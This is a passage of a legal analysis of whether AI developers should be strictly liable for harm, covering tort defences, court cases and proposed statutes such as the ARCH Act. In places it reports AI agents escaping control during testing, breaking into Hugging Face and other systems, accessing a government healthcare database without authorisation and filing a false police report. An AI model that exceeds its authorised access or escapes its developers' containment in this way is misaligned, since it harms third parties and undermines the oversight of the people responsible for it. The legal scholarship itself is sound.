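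The wording of section 24 bars a strict liability claim only when the harm results from the contact that the person sought. Because AI has so many users, a broader reading would leave few people with a claim. A patient who had used the developer's chatbot to plan meals is still a bystander when a stranger uses the same model to attack the hospital. The hospital's position would be different if the attacker got in through an AI assistant that the hospital had installed, because its claim for damaged equipment would then arise from a service it chose to use.

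### The Hanford contractors

Section 521 of the Second Restatement exempts activities that public officers, public employees and common carriers perform under a public duty. A common carrier is a business, such as a railway, that has to accept the public's goods. It would be harsh to make a railway carry explosives and then hold it strictly liable when they go off.

The Ninth Circuit's *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008) concerned the scope of the exemption. In the 1940s, DuPont and other contractors ran the Hanford plant in Washington State, which made plutonium for the atomic bomb programme. The plant released radioactive iodine, which reached people mainly through milk from nearby farms. Thousands of people sued after the government disclosed the releases in 1990.

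The contractors argued that they had served the country in wartime at the government's request. The court called the question close but ruled against them because no law had required them to operate the plant. It warned against confusing a legal duty with "popular notions of patriotic duty".

AI developers would have the same difficulty claiming the exemption. A company that chooses to build models for the military has no legal duty to do so, and a developer that can refuse customers is not a common carrier. Staff at a government laboratory that tests dangerous agents would have a better claim. Some courts may apply the exemption more broadly than the Ninth Circuit did. The Ninth Circuit noted that a federal judge in Kentucky had exempted a nuclear facility without requiring a legal duty, on the ground that Kentucky law extends the exemption to activities of public necessity.

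After losing this argument, the Hanford contractors could still contest causation and damages, which were the only issues for the jury when six plaintiffs went to trial in 2005. Two people with thyroid cancer won $227,508 and $317,251. Three others lost, and the sixth lost at a second trial after the first jury could not agree.

### Following the safety rules

A developer cannot defeat a strict liability claim by proving that it met every safety standard, because the plaintiff does not have to show that it violated one. The Future of Life Institute's model bill describes it as settled law that liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies regardless of "compliance with industry practice".

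The Hanford contractors also tried a version of this defence, asking the court to treat the maximum radiation doses recommended by project scientists as federal limits. The Ninth Circuit refused because the figures were internal guidelines without the force of law, though it accepted that binding federal limits would have displaced state liability. AI developers publish frameworks describing what they will test and when they will hold a model back. A company's own framework is an even weaker basis for immunity than the Hanford guidelines, which at least came from a programme under the US Army.

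The contractors also said that nobody in the 1940s knew what radioactive iodine could do. The court held that the harm only had to fall within a general field of danger that the contractors should have anticipated. On that reasoning, a developer whose agents broke into a hospital could not escape liability just because nobody had predicted the particular method the agents used.

Regulation can still help a developer when a court decides whether strict liability applies. Boston found that judges treat safety regulations as evidence that reasonable care can control a risk, which counts against strict liability. If the defendant broke the regulations, judges may reason that the plaintiff has a good negligence claim and does not need strict liability. New safety rules for AI could therefore make courts less willing to call AI development abnormally dangerous, whether or not developers obey them.

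Careful conduct also protects against punitive damages, as it did for Reaction Motors after its engine tests.

### Terms of service

A developer's contract may cap the damages a customer can recover, or send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. Courts do not enforce every such term, particularly when someone has been badly hurt, but they will often hold a business to a cap it accepted. The contract does not bind people who never agreed to it. The patients' families can sue regardless of the terms the attacker accepted when he opened his account, and a licence attached to published weights can bind only those who take the weights under it.

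Some patients will have accepted the developer's terms themselves, because so many people use chatbots. If those terms require arbitration of "any dispute", the developer could argue that they cover a claim over the patient's death. A judge would probably resist this argument, since the attack had nothing to do with the patient's account, but it is not frivolous.

Contracts can also shift the cost after a bystander wins. In an indemnity clause, a deployer promises to reimburse the developer for other people's claims, though the victim can still collect from the developer. The Future of Life Institute asserts in its bill that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses with limited ability to test or safeguard the models. The bill would void indemnities for liability under it and override liability caps and arbitration clauses, although federal arbitration law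 might block that last step.

If such indemnities are common, strict liability would put less pressure on developers than its supporters expect. Developers would still face that pressure if deployers demanded lower prices or safer models in exchange for taking the risk, or if deployers could not afford to honour the indemnities.

### Is a model's output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars some tort claims based on speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the company behind a chatbot service he had used. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds.

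Judge Anne Conway let the lawsuit against Character AI continue in May 2025. According to a report published by the Free Speech Center, she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", leaving open whether it was. She also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds this odd, because it is unclear what First Amendment role the company has if it does not claim to be the publisher.

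The company had argued that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises Conway's analysis of the free-speech issues as cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that her ruling was wrong. The company had no automatic right to appeal at that point, and the parties later settled, so the case produced no final answer on those issues.

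Later cases have not supplied one either. In July 2026 Google failed to win dismissal of the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false AI statements (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A defendant can be liable for defamation even when everyone agrees that the words are speech.

A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to the hospital cases because the victim was not the chatbot's user. His widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defence (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's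 Crimes*). A right to receive information, which helped the company in *Garcia*, looks much less attractive when the recipient is planning a murder.

If courts treat output as speech, strict liability will be more vulnerable than negligence to a First Amendment challenge. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault on publishers and broadcasters for defamation. A developer would ask for the same protection when its model had only given an attacker information. The argument is much weaker when an agent breaks into a network itself, because the commands used to break in are not statements, whether a person or an agent enters them.

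Publishing weights raises a different speech question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody exchanges ideas by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, though researchers do learn from studying them. The developer in the open-weights case could therefore make a respectable free-speech argument, but the public's interest in preventing deadly attacks would weigh heavily against it.

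### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, an online service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. This is why people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post.

The protection does not cover a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information. An AI model composes its answers, though a developer might argue that it merely rearranges what other people wrote or follows a user's prompt. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that the statute would not protect material an AI system generates. The statute is even less relevant to the internal-testing case, because that claim concerns a break-in, not publication.

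A platform that stores other people's models has a better argument than the developer that made and published the original weights, because the platform can argue that the weights are information from somebody else. It could argue this, for example, if a hobbyist uploaded an altered model and a stranger used it against a hospital.

### Following the government's orders

A federal contractor can sometimes share the government's immunity. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors that follow the government's specifications. The Ninth Circuit later held that this defence can cover a production process as well as the design of equipment. The defence did not help the Hanford contractors, because a federal statute on nuclear accidents had displaced it.

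The Supreme Court limited the defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A worker for Fluor, a military contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, turned out to be a Taliban operative. In 2016 he killed five people with a bomb he had built on the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army blamed Fluor for failing to supervise the man as the Army had instructed. The court voted six to three to let Hencely's suit proceed, because *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing the plaintiff is suing over.

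Justice Alito warned in dissent that such suits would make courts examine military decisions and might discourage companies from accepting the work. Congress could widen the protection by statute, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in its summary of the decision.

The military might hire a developer to test attacking agents and order it to keep them isolated. If the agents get out because the developer ignored that order, the contractor defence does not protect it under *Hencely*. The case is harder if the developer obeyed every instruction. A negligence plaintiff would have to identify a mistake that the government did not order, whereas a strict liability claim is based on the activity itself, which the government did order. The contractor defence may therefore be stronger against strict liability than against negligence, and a bystander would be wise to plead both.

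The table lists the defences the developer could raise against claims by the company whose systems the agents entered and by the patients' families. It does not cover criminal misuse.

| Defence | Internal-testing case | Hosted-model case | Open-weights case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed risk or sought a benefit | No | No; it works against customers | No; it works against people who run the model |
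| Victim's own fault | Possible, if the company's security was poor | No; it may reduce the hospital's own claim | No; it may reduce the hospital's own claim |
| Public duty | Only if the law required the testing | No | No |
| Contract terms | No, unless the company had agreed to them | Unlikely, even if a patient had an account | No |
| Free speech | Very weak | Stronger if the model only gave information | Arguable for publishing the weights |
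| Section 230 | No | Weak, because the model composed the output | Weak for the developer, better for a hosting platform |
| Government contractor | Only if the government ordered the test | No | No |

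## Whether courts could adopt the rule themselves

A developer needs these defences only if a court decides that strict liability applies to its work, and no court appears to have decided that yet. A court could do so without a statute, because judges created the doctrine and have extended it before. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could apply it to AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties if they are persuaded of the dangers, or a state legislature could instruct them to.

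### A question for the judge

If a patient's family sued the developer in the hosted-model case, their complaint would probably include separate claims, called counts, for negligence and for abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would ask the judge to dismiss the second count, arguing that even if everything the family alleges is true, the law does not impose strict liability on AI developers.

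The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. A comment in the Second Restatement explains that jurors can say how a reasonable person would have behaved, but classifying an activity means deciding whether an enterprise must pay for its accidents however carefully it operates, and a community's prosperity may depend on that enterprise. The Third Restatement also leaves the decision to the court. If the judge rules for the family on this question, a jury still decides whether the model caused the death and how much the developer owes, as juries did for the Hanford plaintiffs.

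A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Only the state's highest court can decide the question for the whole state, and a developer can often settle a case before it gets that far. Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related suits, which families had filed in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. A family usually has one claim, while a developer may face hundreds, so the developer has more reason to pay to avoid a bad precedent.

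Many of these cases would end up in federal court, which can hear a tort claim between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. A federal judge has to predict what the state's highest court would do, as Posner did for Illinois in the tank car case. This tends to help developers. In *Todd v. Société Bic* (1994), about a child who started a fatal fire with a cigarette lighter, Posner's court said that a federal judge who must choose between restricting liability under state law and greatly expanding it should restrict it. The judge can also ask the state's highest court, as the federal judge did in *Burkett*, which the plaintiff lost. Asking that court is probably the quickest way to get an authoritative answer.

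### Texas, North Carolina and the place of injury

In some states the family would have little chance. The Texas Supreme Court rejected *Rylands* in *Turner v. Big Lake Oil Co.* (1936), after salt water escaped from an oil company's ponds and damaged a neighbour's pasture and water holes. It reasoned that storing water was a natural use of land in a dry state, even if it was not in rainy England, and required proof of negligence. Texas courts have since generally refused to recognise a separate claim for abnormally dangerous activities. *Crosstex v. Gardiner* (2016), a dispute over a noisy gas compressor station, may leave a narrow opening, because the Texas Supreme Court said there that a nuisance claim without intent or negligence would require abnormally dangerous conduct.

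North Carolina accepts strict liability for blasting but has hardly extended it to other activities. A state appeals court said in *Kinsey v. Spann* (2000) that only blasting counted as ultrahazardous in the state. A plaintiff would have to persuade the state's supreme court to treat blasting as one example of a wider category, and that court's 2013 ruling on stolen guns gives little reason to think it would agree.

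Courts may apply the law of a state other than the developer's home state. In injury cases, most American courts apply the law of the place where the injury happened unless another state has a closer connection to the dispute. If an attack using a California company's model kills patients in Houston, a court might well apply Texas law. An attack on hospitals in ten states could leave some families with a strict liability claim and others without one.

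If the highest court of a single large state adopted strict liability, developers might change their practices everywhere, because they cannot easily build a safer model for one state and a riskier one for the rest.

### Should judges extend the doctrine?

Supporters of a judge-made rule can point out that the test is worded generally and that neither Restatement limits strict liability to a fixed list of activities. Porcaro calls the doctrine a ready-made framework for deciding who should pay when models go wrong, and Henson agrees that existing law fits AI.

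In practice, however, courts have added few activities in recent decades. New Jersey's supreme court added the dumping of toxic waste in *Ventron* (1983), overruling its own 1876 rejection of *Rylands*, and the processing of radium in *T & E Industries v. Safety Light* (1991), but such additions have since been rare. In *Ely v. Cabot Oil & Gas* (2014), a federal court held that gas drilling by hydraulic fracturing, which residents of a Pennsylvania town blamed for polluting their water, was not abnormally dangerous. One reason for the slowdown is that Congress made companies strictly liable by statute for cleaning up many contaminated sites, which reduced the need for courts to extend the common law. No comparable statute covers AI, so judges' recent caution does not show that they would refuse to add AI development.

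Supporters can also point out that judges applied the doctrine to rocket and jet-age engine tests without waiting for a legislature. Opponents can reply that an engine is a physical machine, whereas courts have been slow to fit software into tort law, and states are still undecided on whether it is a product. In the interview *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (Kaplinsky and Geistfeld 2026), New York University law professor Mark Geistfeld explains that courts had long separated products from services by asking whether a thing was tangible. This test gave them so little trouble that New York's highest court did not define "product" for tort purposes until a few years ago.

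Courts are becoming less reluctant. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* gives the example of Snap, whose "speed filter" showed how fast a user was moving and was involved in serious car accidents. A federal appeals court let a claim over the filter's design go ahead, without ruling that the design was defective. Geistfeld also mentions verdicts in the spring of 2026 that treated social media algorithms as defective products.

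Most of this reluctance concerns products liability, which matters less here. A judge can decide that running agents capable of breaking into other companies' computers is abnormally dangerous without deciding whether the agents are a product, just as Tamura did not have to decide whether Lockheed's rocket motor was one. Many computer intrusions cause no physical damage, which is a bigger obstacle.

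California and New York have both passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which weakens another argument for judicial action, that legislatures move too slowly to keep up with AI. According to the findings in California's law, which Ramakrishnan quotes, safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A developer could tell a judge that the legislature already considered the problem and chose a standard of care. The family could answer that a law about disclosure does not settle who pays for a death. This seems the better reading, since a legislature that wanted to abolish a common-law claim would normally say so.

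The British Columbia Law Institute (2024) designed its recommendations on AI so that either the province's legislature or its courts could adopt them. The institute's committee did not think strict liability was the only solution and preferred to adapt existing tort law, according to the *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*.

### One judge's evidence and yesterday's models

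Judges know little about how AI models work, and both supporters and opponents of strict liability can cite this. Porcaro argues that negligence might force judges and juries to decipher cutting-edge research to work out what reasonable care requires, whereas strict liability "dispenses with all of that". He is right about cases that arise after a court has classified the activity as abnormally dangerous. But to classify it, a judge must decide how much danger remains despite reasonable care, which requires understanding much of the same research. Strict liability would replace many technical disputes about particular accidents with one large dispute about the activity, and a mistake in that dispute would affect every later case.

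A judge would also make that decision on the evidence from a single lawsuit. The judge can hear experts and appoint a neutral one, but the parties choose most of the evidence to help them win. A legislature can question many companies, write a numerical threshold and change it two years later, while a court has to wait for another case before it can revise its rule.

Ramakrishnan prefers that courts take smaller steps within negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. He also thinks judges could dismiss weak claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that the evidence could not show a breach. These tools let a court adjust liability for one kind of accident at a time. They would not help a plaintiff if the jury found that the developer had been careful.

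A ruling that creates strict liability would normally apply to conduct that took place before it. New York's highest court applied its 1969 rule in *Spano* to blasting from 1962. New Jersey's radium decision reached back further, to processing that had ended in 1926, 65 years before the ruling. A developer could likewise be held strictly liable for a model it released before any AI company had been held liable on that basis. It would have had no chance to set its prices or buy insurance to account for the rule, and if it had published the weights, it could not take them back.

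State courts can limit a new rule to future cases, but they seldom do, partly because the plaintiff who persuaded the court would then get nothing. Statutes usually apply only to later conduct, which is an advantage of legislation. Still, several facts reduce the unfairness of applying a court's new rule to past conduct. Deadlines for filing suit bar many old claims, and developers have known since at least 2024 that scholars were proposing this rule. Developers have also warned the public about the dangers.

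These objections are weaker against a rule limited to internal testing than against one covering every frontier model. In a case about internal testing, a judge could look at what the developer's agents had done and follow the rocket precedents, and developers could respond to the rule by isolating their test machines. A court asked to extend strict liability to all releases would have to estimate the danger of misuse by strangers and weigh it against benefits that no party to the case could measure.

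### What plaintiffs pleaded in 2026

In July 2026 Porcaro predicted that someone would eventually ask a court to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous. None of the prominent suits against developers that year relies on that theory.

California's suit of November 16 relies on two other laws. The caption of the Attorney General's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that lets public authorities stop a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The state also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly.

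The state accuses OpenAI of making misleading promises about safety as well as being careless. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A plaintiff suing in strict liability could use the larger number as evidence that the danger persists, though OpenAI could reply that the incidents came from a weakness in its precautions that better ones would fix. OpenAI has also responded publicly that every major lab has the same problem. That response might help the plaintiff more, because it suggests that the danger does not come from one company's carelessness.

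The nuisance claim could still bring a court close to the doctrine. Under the Second Restatement, someone who unintentionally creates a nuisance can be liable if the conduct was negligent, reckless or abnormally dangerous. California has little need to argue abnormal danger while it has so much evidence of alleged carelessness, and a judge who agreed with the state about fault would have no reason to consider it.

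Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on November 12. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, names only that statute in its caption, but its opening pages read much like an argument about residual risk. The nonprofits say the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems". They cite incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, including an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

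The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies. Strict liability is poorly suited to that because it normally only makes a company pay for damage. The Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions, but private plaintiffs can sue under it only if they have lost money or property, and they cannot recover damages. So even a complete victory for the nonprofits would not establish that an AI developer must compensate people it injures without fault. Nor would a victory in the September suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose lawyers also represent the nonprofits.

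People who do seek compensation have chosen more familiar claims. In June, Michael Lines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The caption of Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists strict products liability for defective design and failure to warn, several kinds of negligence, and unfair competition. Florida also sued both defendants that month. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, its ten counts are four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for products liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance.

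These choices reflect the facts of the cases more than the doctrine's prospects. Someone hurt while using a chatbot can seek strict liability under products liability law without having to show that the developer's activity is abnormally dangerous. A company whose data an agent has copied would struggle to prove physical harm. The doctrine best suits a bystander who suffers bodily injury or property damage from a developer's own agents, and no such plaintiff has come forward. Practising lawyers have nevertheless begun to take an interest. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

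### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, whose Restatements shaped this doctrine, is now working on AI. Its *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced that the governing Council had approved a project on civil liability in October 2024. The project will produce Principles rather than a Restatement because there are too few decided cases to restate. The drafters instead apply existing tort law to likely situations and explain their reasoning. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would probably not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

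Two professors, Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, are drafting the Principles as its reporters. In May 2026 Geistfeld described the first sections. One applies common-law tort principles to AI models and systems, and the next requires anyone who distributes, provides or releases a model or system to exercise reasonable care. He did not mention a section on abnormally dangerous activities. The project therefore starts with a duty of care, but that does not rule out strict liability. Blasters, for example, owe a duty of care and are also strictly liable.

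Both reporters have expressed doubts about stricter rules in their own scholarship. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, and Geistfeld argues that making commercial AI distributors strictly liable as enterprises would greatly raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance. Geistfeld is criticizing a broader rule than one for abnormally dangerous activities, and neither man's articles commit the American Law Institute. The Institute's web page for the project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, names dozens of advisers with varied interests. They include judges from three federal appeals courts, lawyers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and Christiane Wendehorst, a Vienna professor whom Ramakrishnan lists among the scholars who favor alternatives to negligence.

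The American Law Institute says the advisers and a group of consulting members met online on June 26, 2026, to discuss a draft. It shares its drafts only with members and participants. The Council and then the membership must approve a finished draft. Geistfeld expects the project to take "easily a decade", but he says courts will cite preliminary drafts, so the project could influence judges much sooner.

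He also doubts that the members would approve rules the reporters had invented, or that courts would defer to them. The Institute was bolder in 1938, when Bohlen had few decisions to support his broad rule for ultrahazardous activities, and courts later applied that rule to rocket motors. Judges who wanted to adopt a similar rule for frontier AI could cite the Principles if the reporters proposed one, but if the Principles support only negligence, developers will be able to cite them against going further.

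## What a statute would do

A legislature can adopt strict liability without waiting for a suitable plaintiff. It can also settle matters that a court deciding a single accident would probably leave open, such as which companies the rule covers, how much harm triggers it, which defences remain and when it takes effect. And it can call an activity abnormally dangerous without applying either Restatement's test.

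In a statement posted on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Mackenzie Arnold cites strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment as a precedent for AI. The best-known example is the Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980. It requires certain parties, including a contaminated site's owners and businesses that sent waste there, to pay for the cleanup, and allows only a few defences, such as an act of war. Courts have applied it to waste dumped long before 1980. It doesn't compensate people whom the waste made ill.

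Superfund covers some companies that had given up control of the waste before it leaked, but the Supreme Court has refused to extend it to ordinary suppliers. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), Shell had sold pesticide to a distributor, knowing that some of it spilled during deliveries. The Court held that Shell was selling a useful product, not arranging to dispose of waste. A legislature that wants AI developers to pay for harm other people cause with their models would therefore need to write that into the statute. Arnold would hold developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. He also suggests considering strict liability when criminals misuse stolen or published weights.

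### The ARCH Act's declaration

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, drafted a model state law of this kind and published it on July 24, 2026. The seven-page bill, called the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, or ARCH Act, has no force unless a state passes it.

Section 5 declares a frontier developer's "development, training, and release" of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law. A judge would no longer have to decide how much risk remains after reasonable care or whether AI is in common usage. The developer is strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm" that a frontier model causes. Under section 4, the developer cannot argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

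A company counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill puts the number in brackets so each state can choose its own. A parent company also counts if it manages the work.

The bill applies its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to the developer, although the Future of Life Institute's one-page summary describes the covered models as those trained with more than that number. A large developer's small distilled model could therefore be covered, while a laboratory that has never done a training run that large is exempt, however dangerous its models are.

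The model must also be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and to cause catastrophic harm. Developers would find it hard to contest the second of these conditions once their model had caused a catastrophe.

### A hundred deaths in a year

Under section 3, harm is catastrophic if an AI model causes any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
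- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, health or safety.

The deaths and injuries can accumulate from separate events over twelve months and across all of a developer's models, so the bill could cover much more than the pandemics and cyberattacks that its supporters usually mention. A hundred wrong diagnoses or suicides linked to one company's chatbots might qualify. The common law's limit on the kind of harm covered would exclude most of those deaths, but the bill has no such limit.

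Adding up deaths in this way also makes liability depend on a company's size. Suppose two equally dangerous chatbots each cause one death a year for every two million users. The developer with 20 million users falls below the threshold with ten deaths, while the one with 400 million has 200 and is strictly liable for all of them. The family of the fortieth victim would not know whether it had a claim until the hundredth person died, though the bill allows six years to sue after the injury is discovered.

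The infrastructure test has no numerical threshold, so a long power cut could qualify even if nobody died. Shops might then try to recover lost sales, which the common law rule does not cover. The bill gives a claim to "any person suffering catastrophic harm" but leaves unclear whether that includes a shop that has only lost sales.

The bill has a more serious ambiguity about smaller accidents. The declaration in section 5 is not limited to catastrophes, and section 8 preserves every existing common-law claim. A widow whose husband was a model's only victim could argue that the legislature has declared frontier development abnormally dangerous, so common-law strict liability covers his death. The institute did not intend this, since its summary calls the activity ultrahazardous "only when" a model causes catastrophic harm. A court would probably follow that purpose, but a state adopting the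 bill would be wise to add that limit to section 5.

Two other proposals cover smaller accidents. The Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a presumption of negligence for those just below them, which a developer could rebut by proving it was careful. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), the institute's companion to the ARCH Act, instead treats frontier models as products. It sets no minimum number of victims and can make deployers liable, but the plaintiff must prove that the model was defective.

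### Developers pay and users are exempt

If several frontier developers worked on a model that caused a disaster, the ARCH Act makes them jointly and severally liable. Suppose the damages are $3 billion, and a court attributes 70 percent of the harm to the company that built the original model and 30 percent to another frontier developer that fine-tuned it. The victims can collect the full $3 billion from the first company, which can then try to recover $900 million from the second.

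The chain includes the developer of any model that others fine-tuned or distilled, even without the developer's consent. If a small laboratory secretly distils a large company's model and the copy causes a catastrophe, the large company may have to pay while the laboratory owes nothing under the Act. The large company's best defence would be that its contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause.

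For open weights, the bill reverses the result that the *Burkett* gun case suggests. For five years after release, a developer that publishes weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them or of any model derived from them, even if a stranger removed the safeguards.

The clause needs clearer wording. It applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines but that presumably means a frontier model. It is also unclear what happens after the five-year limit. The general rule in section 5 has no time limit, so a victim might try to rely on that instead, but a court would probably reject the argument because it would make the five-year limit pointless. The limit may seldom matter in practice, since attackers will usually have better models to choose from by then.

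Section 6 of the ARCH Act exempts almost everyone else, including deployers, hosting companies, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, unless they are frontier developers in the chain or under common control with one. Under the common law, whoever carries on the dangerous activity is strictly liable, and the supplier usually is not. The Act instead makes the developer strictly liable and exempts most of those who use its systems. For example, a security firm could connect another company's agents to the internet, choose their task and not be liable under the Act if the agents shut down a power grid. The victims could still sue the firm in negligence or argue for strict liability at common law, because the exemption covers only claims under the Act.

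Section 7 of the bill bans indemnities, even in contracts signed before the harm occurred. But the ban protects only these exempt businesses, and two frontier developers can still agree on which of them will bear the cost.

The attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involves critical infrastructure. Oddly, the maximum penalty would be lower for a pathogen that killed thousands of people without disrupting any infrastructure than for a power cut. Penalties also fit awkwardly with strict liability, which normally requires a company to compensate its victims without treating it as a wrongdoer.

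### Models already in use

The ARCH Act would take effect 90 days after enactment, another bracketed number. It leaves open whether it covers models released before that date. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in January 2027, a state passes the Act that March, and a stranger uses the weights to cause a catastrophe in 2028. The developer released the weights before the Act passed, and courts usually hesitate to impose new liability for past conduct unless the legislature has clearly told them to.

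The institute's product liability bill covers harm that occurs after the law takes effect, however old the model is. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, goes further. It would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Superfund shows that Congress can impose liability for past conduct, but the case for doing so is weaker when the developer could not have known about the rule. The product liability bill's cutoff seems a reasonable compromise for hosted models, because their developers can still withdraw them, but it is harsher on developers that have already published their models' weights.

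### The ARCH Act and the three test cases

In the internal-testing case, the first difficulty is that section 5 lists development, training and release but not internal use. Testing a model before release is naturally part of developing it, but running a finished model inside the company to automate research or trade on financial markets is less clearly part of development. The victim could answer that the developer is liable for all catastrophic harm a frontier model causes, wherever the model was running.

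But Hugging Face's loss would be too small to qualify under the Act. The July 2026 break-in killed nobody, and nothing reported so far suggests $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act could have applied without any deaths if similar agents had shut down a regional power grid.

The families in the hosted-model case face the same threshold. Unless at least 100 patients die or 500 suffer substantial injury, they would have to show that the hospital was critical infrastructure. The federal definition requires infrastructure to be vital to the whole country, which a single hospital is unlikely to be, but losing a small state's only major trauma centre might endanger public health there.

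If the families pass the threshold, the developer could still argue that the attacker's crime relieves it of liability, because the bill has no general rule on criminal misuse. The open-weights clause expressly covers "any deployment", so the developer could argue that the legislature would have used the same words for hosted models if it had wanted the same result. The families would reply that the bill's purpose is to make developers pay for disasters such as a bioweapon attack, which normally involve a criminal. The families have the better argument, but a sentence in the bill making developers liable for criminal misuse of hosted models would avoid the dispute.

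In the open-weights case, the same number of patients must be harmed, but the clause directly covers the stranger's involvement. The main questions would be whether the attack was foreseeable and happened within five years. The families could also use the product liability bill, which does not excuse a developer that should have known releasing the model would enable the alteration. They would have to prove a defect, perhaps that the safeguards were too easy to remove.

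### Ohm's testimony and the bills in Congress

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed a rule without the ARCH Act's high thresholds. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Ohm asked senators to consider strict liability when an agent physically injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. Under that rule, a single patient's death could trigger liability. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would apply the rule to deployers as well as developers, which would close the gap that the ARCH Act leaves for the security firm.

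For other losses, Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, for damages and losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. This would suit Hugging Face much better than strict liability for physical harm, because the statute's definition of loss already includes the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems. At present, a victim may struggle to show that anyone at the developer intended the intrusion. Ohm also thinks state tort law and federal consumer protection law could provide some accountability, but he told Liu that without clearer legislation there would be "a lot of confusing case law".

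The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would require fault, although Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, summed up his own view in terms that describe strict liability: "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives a different test for developers, under which a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

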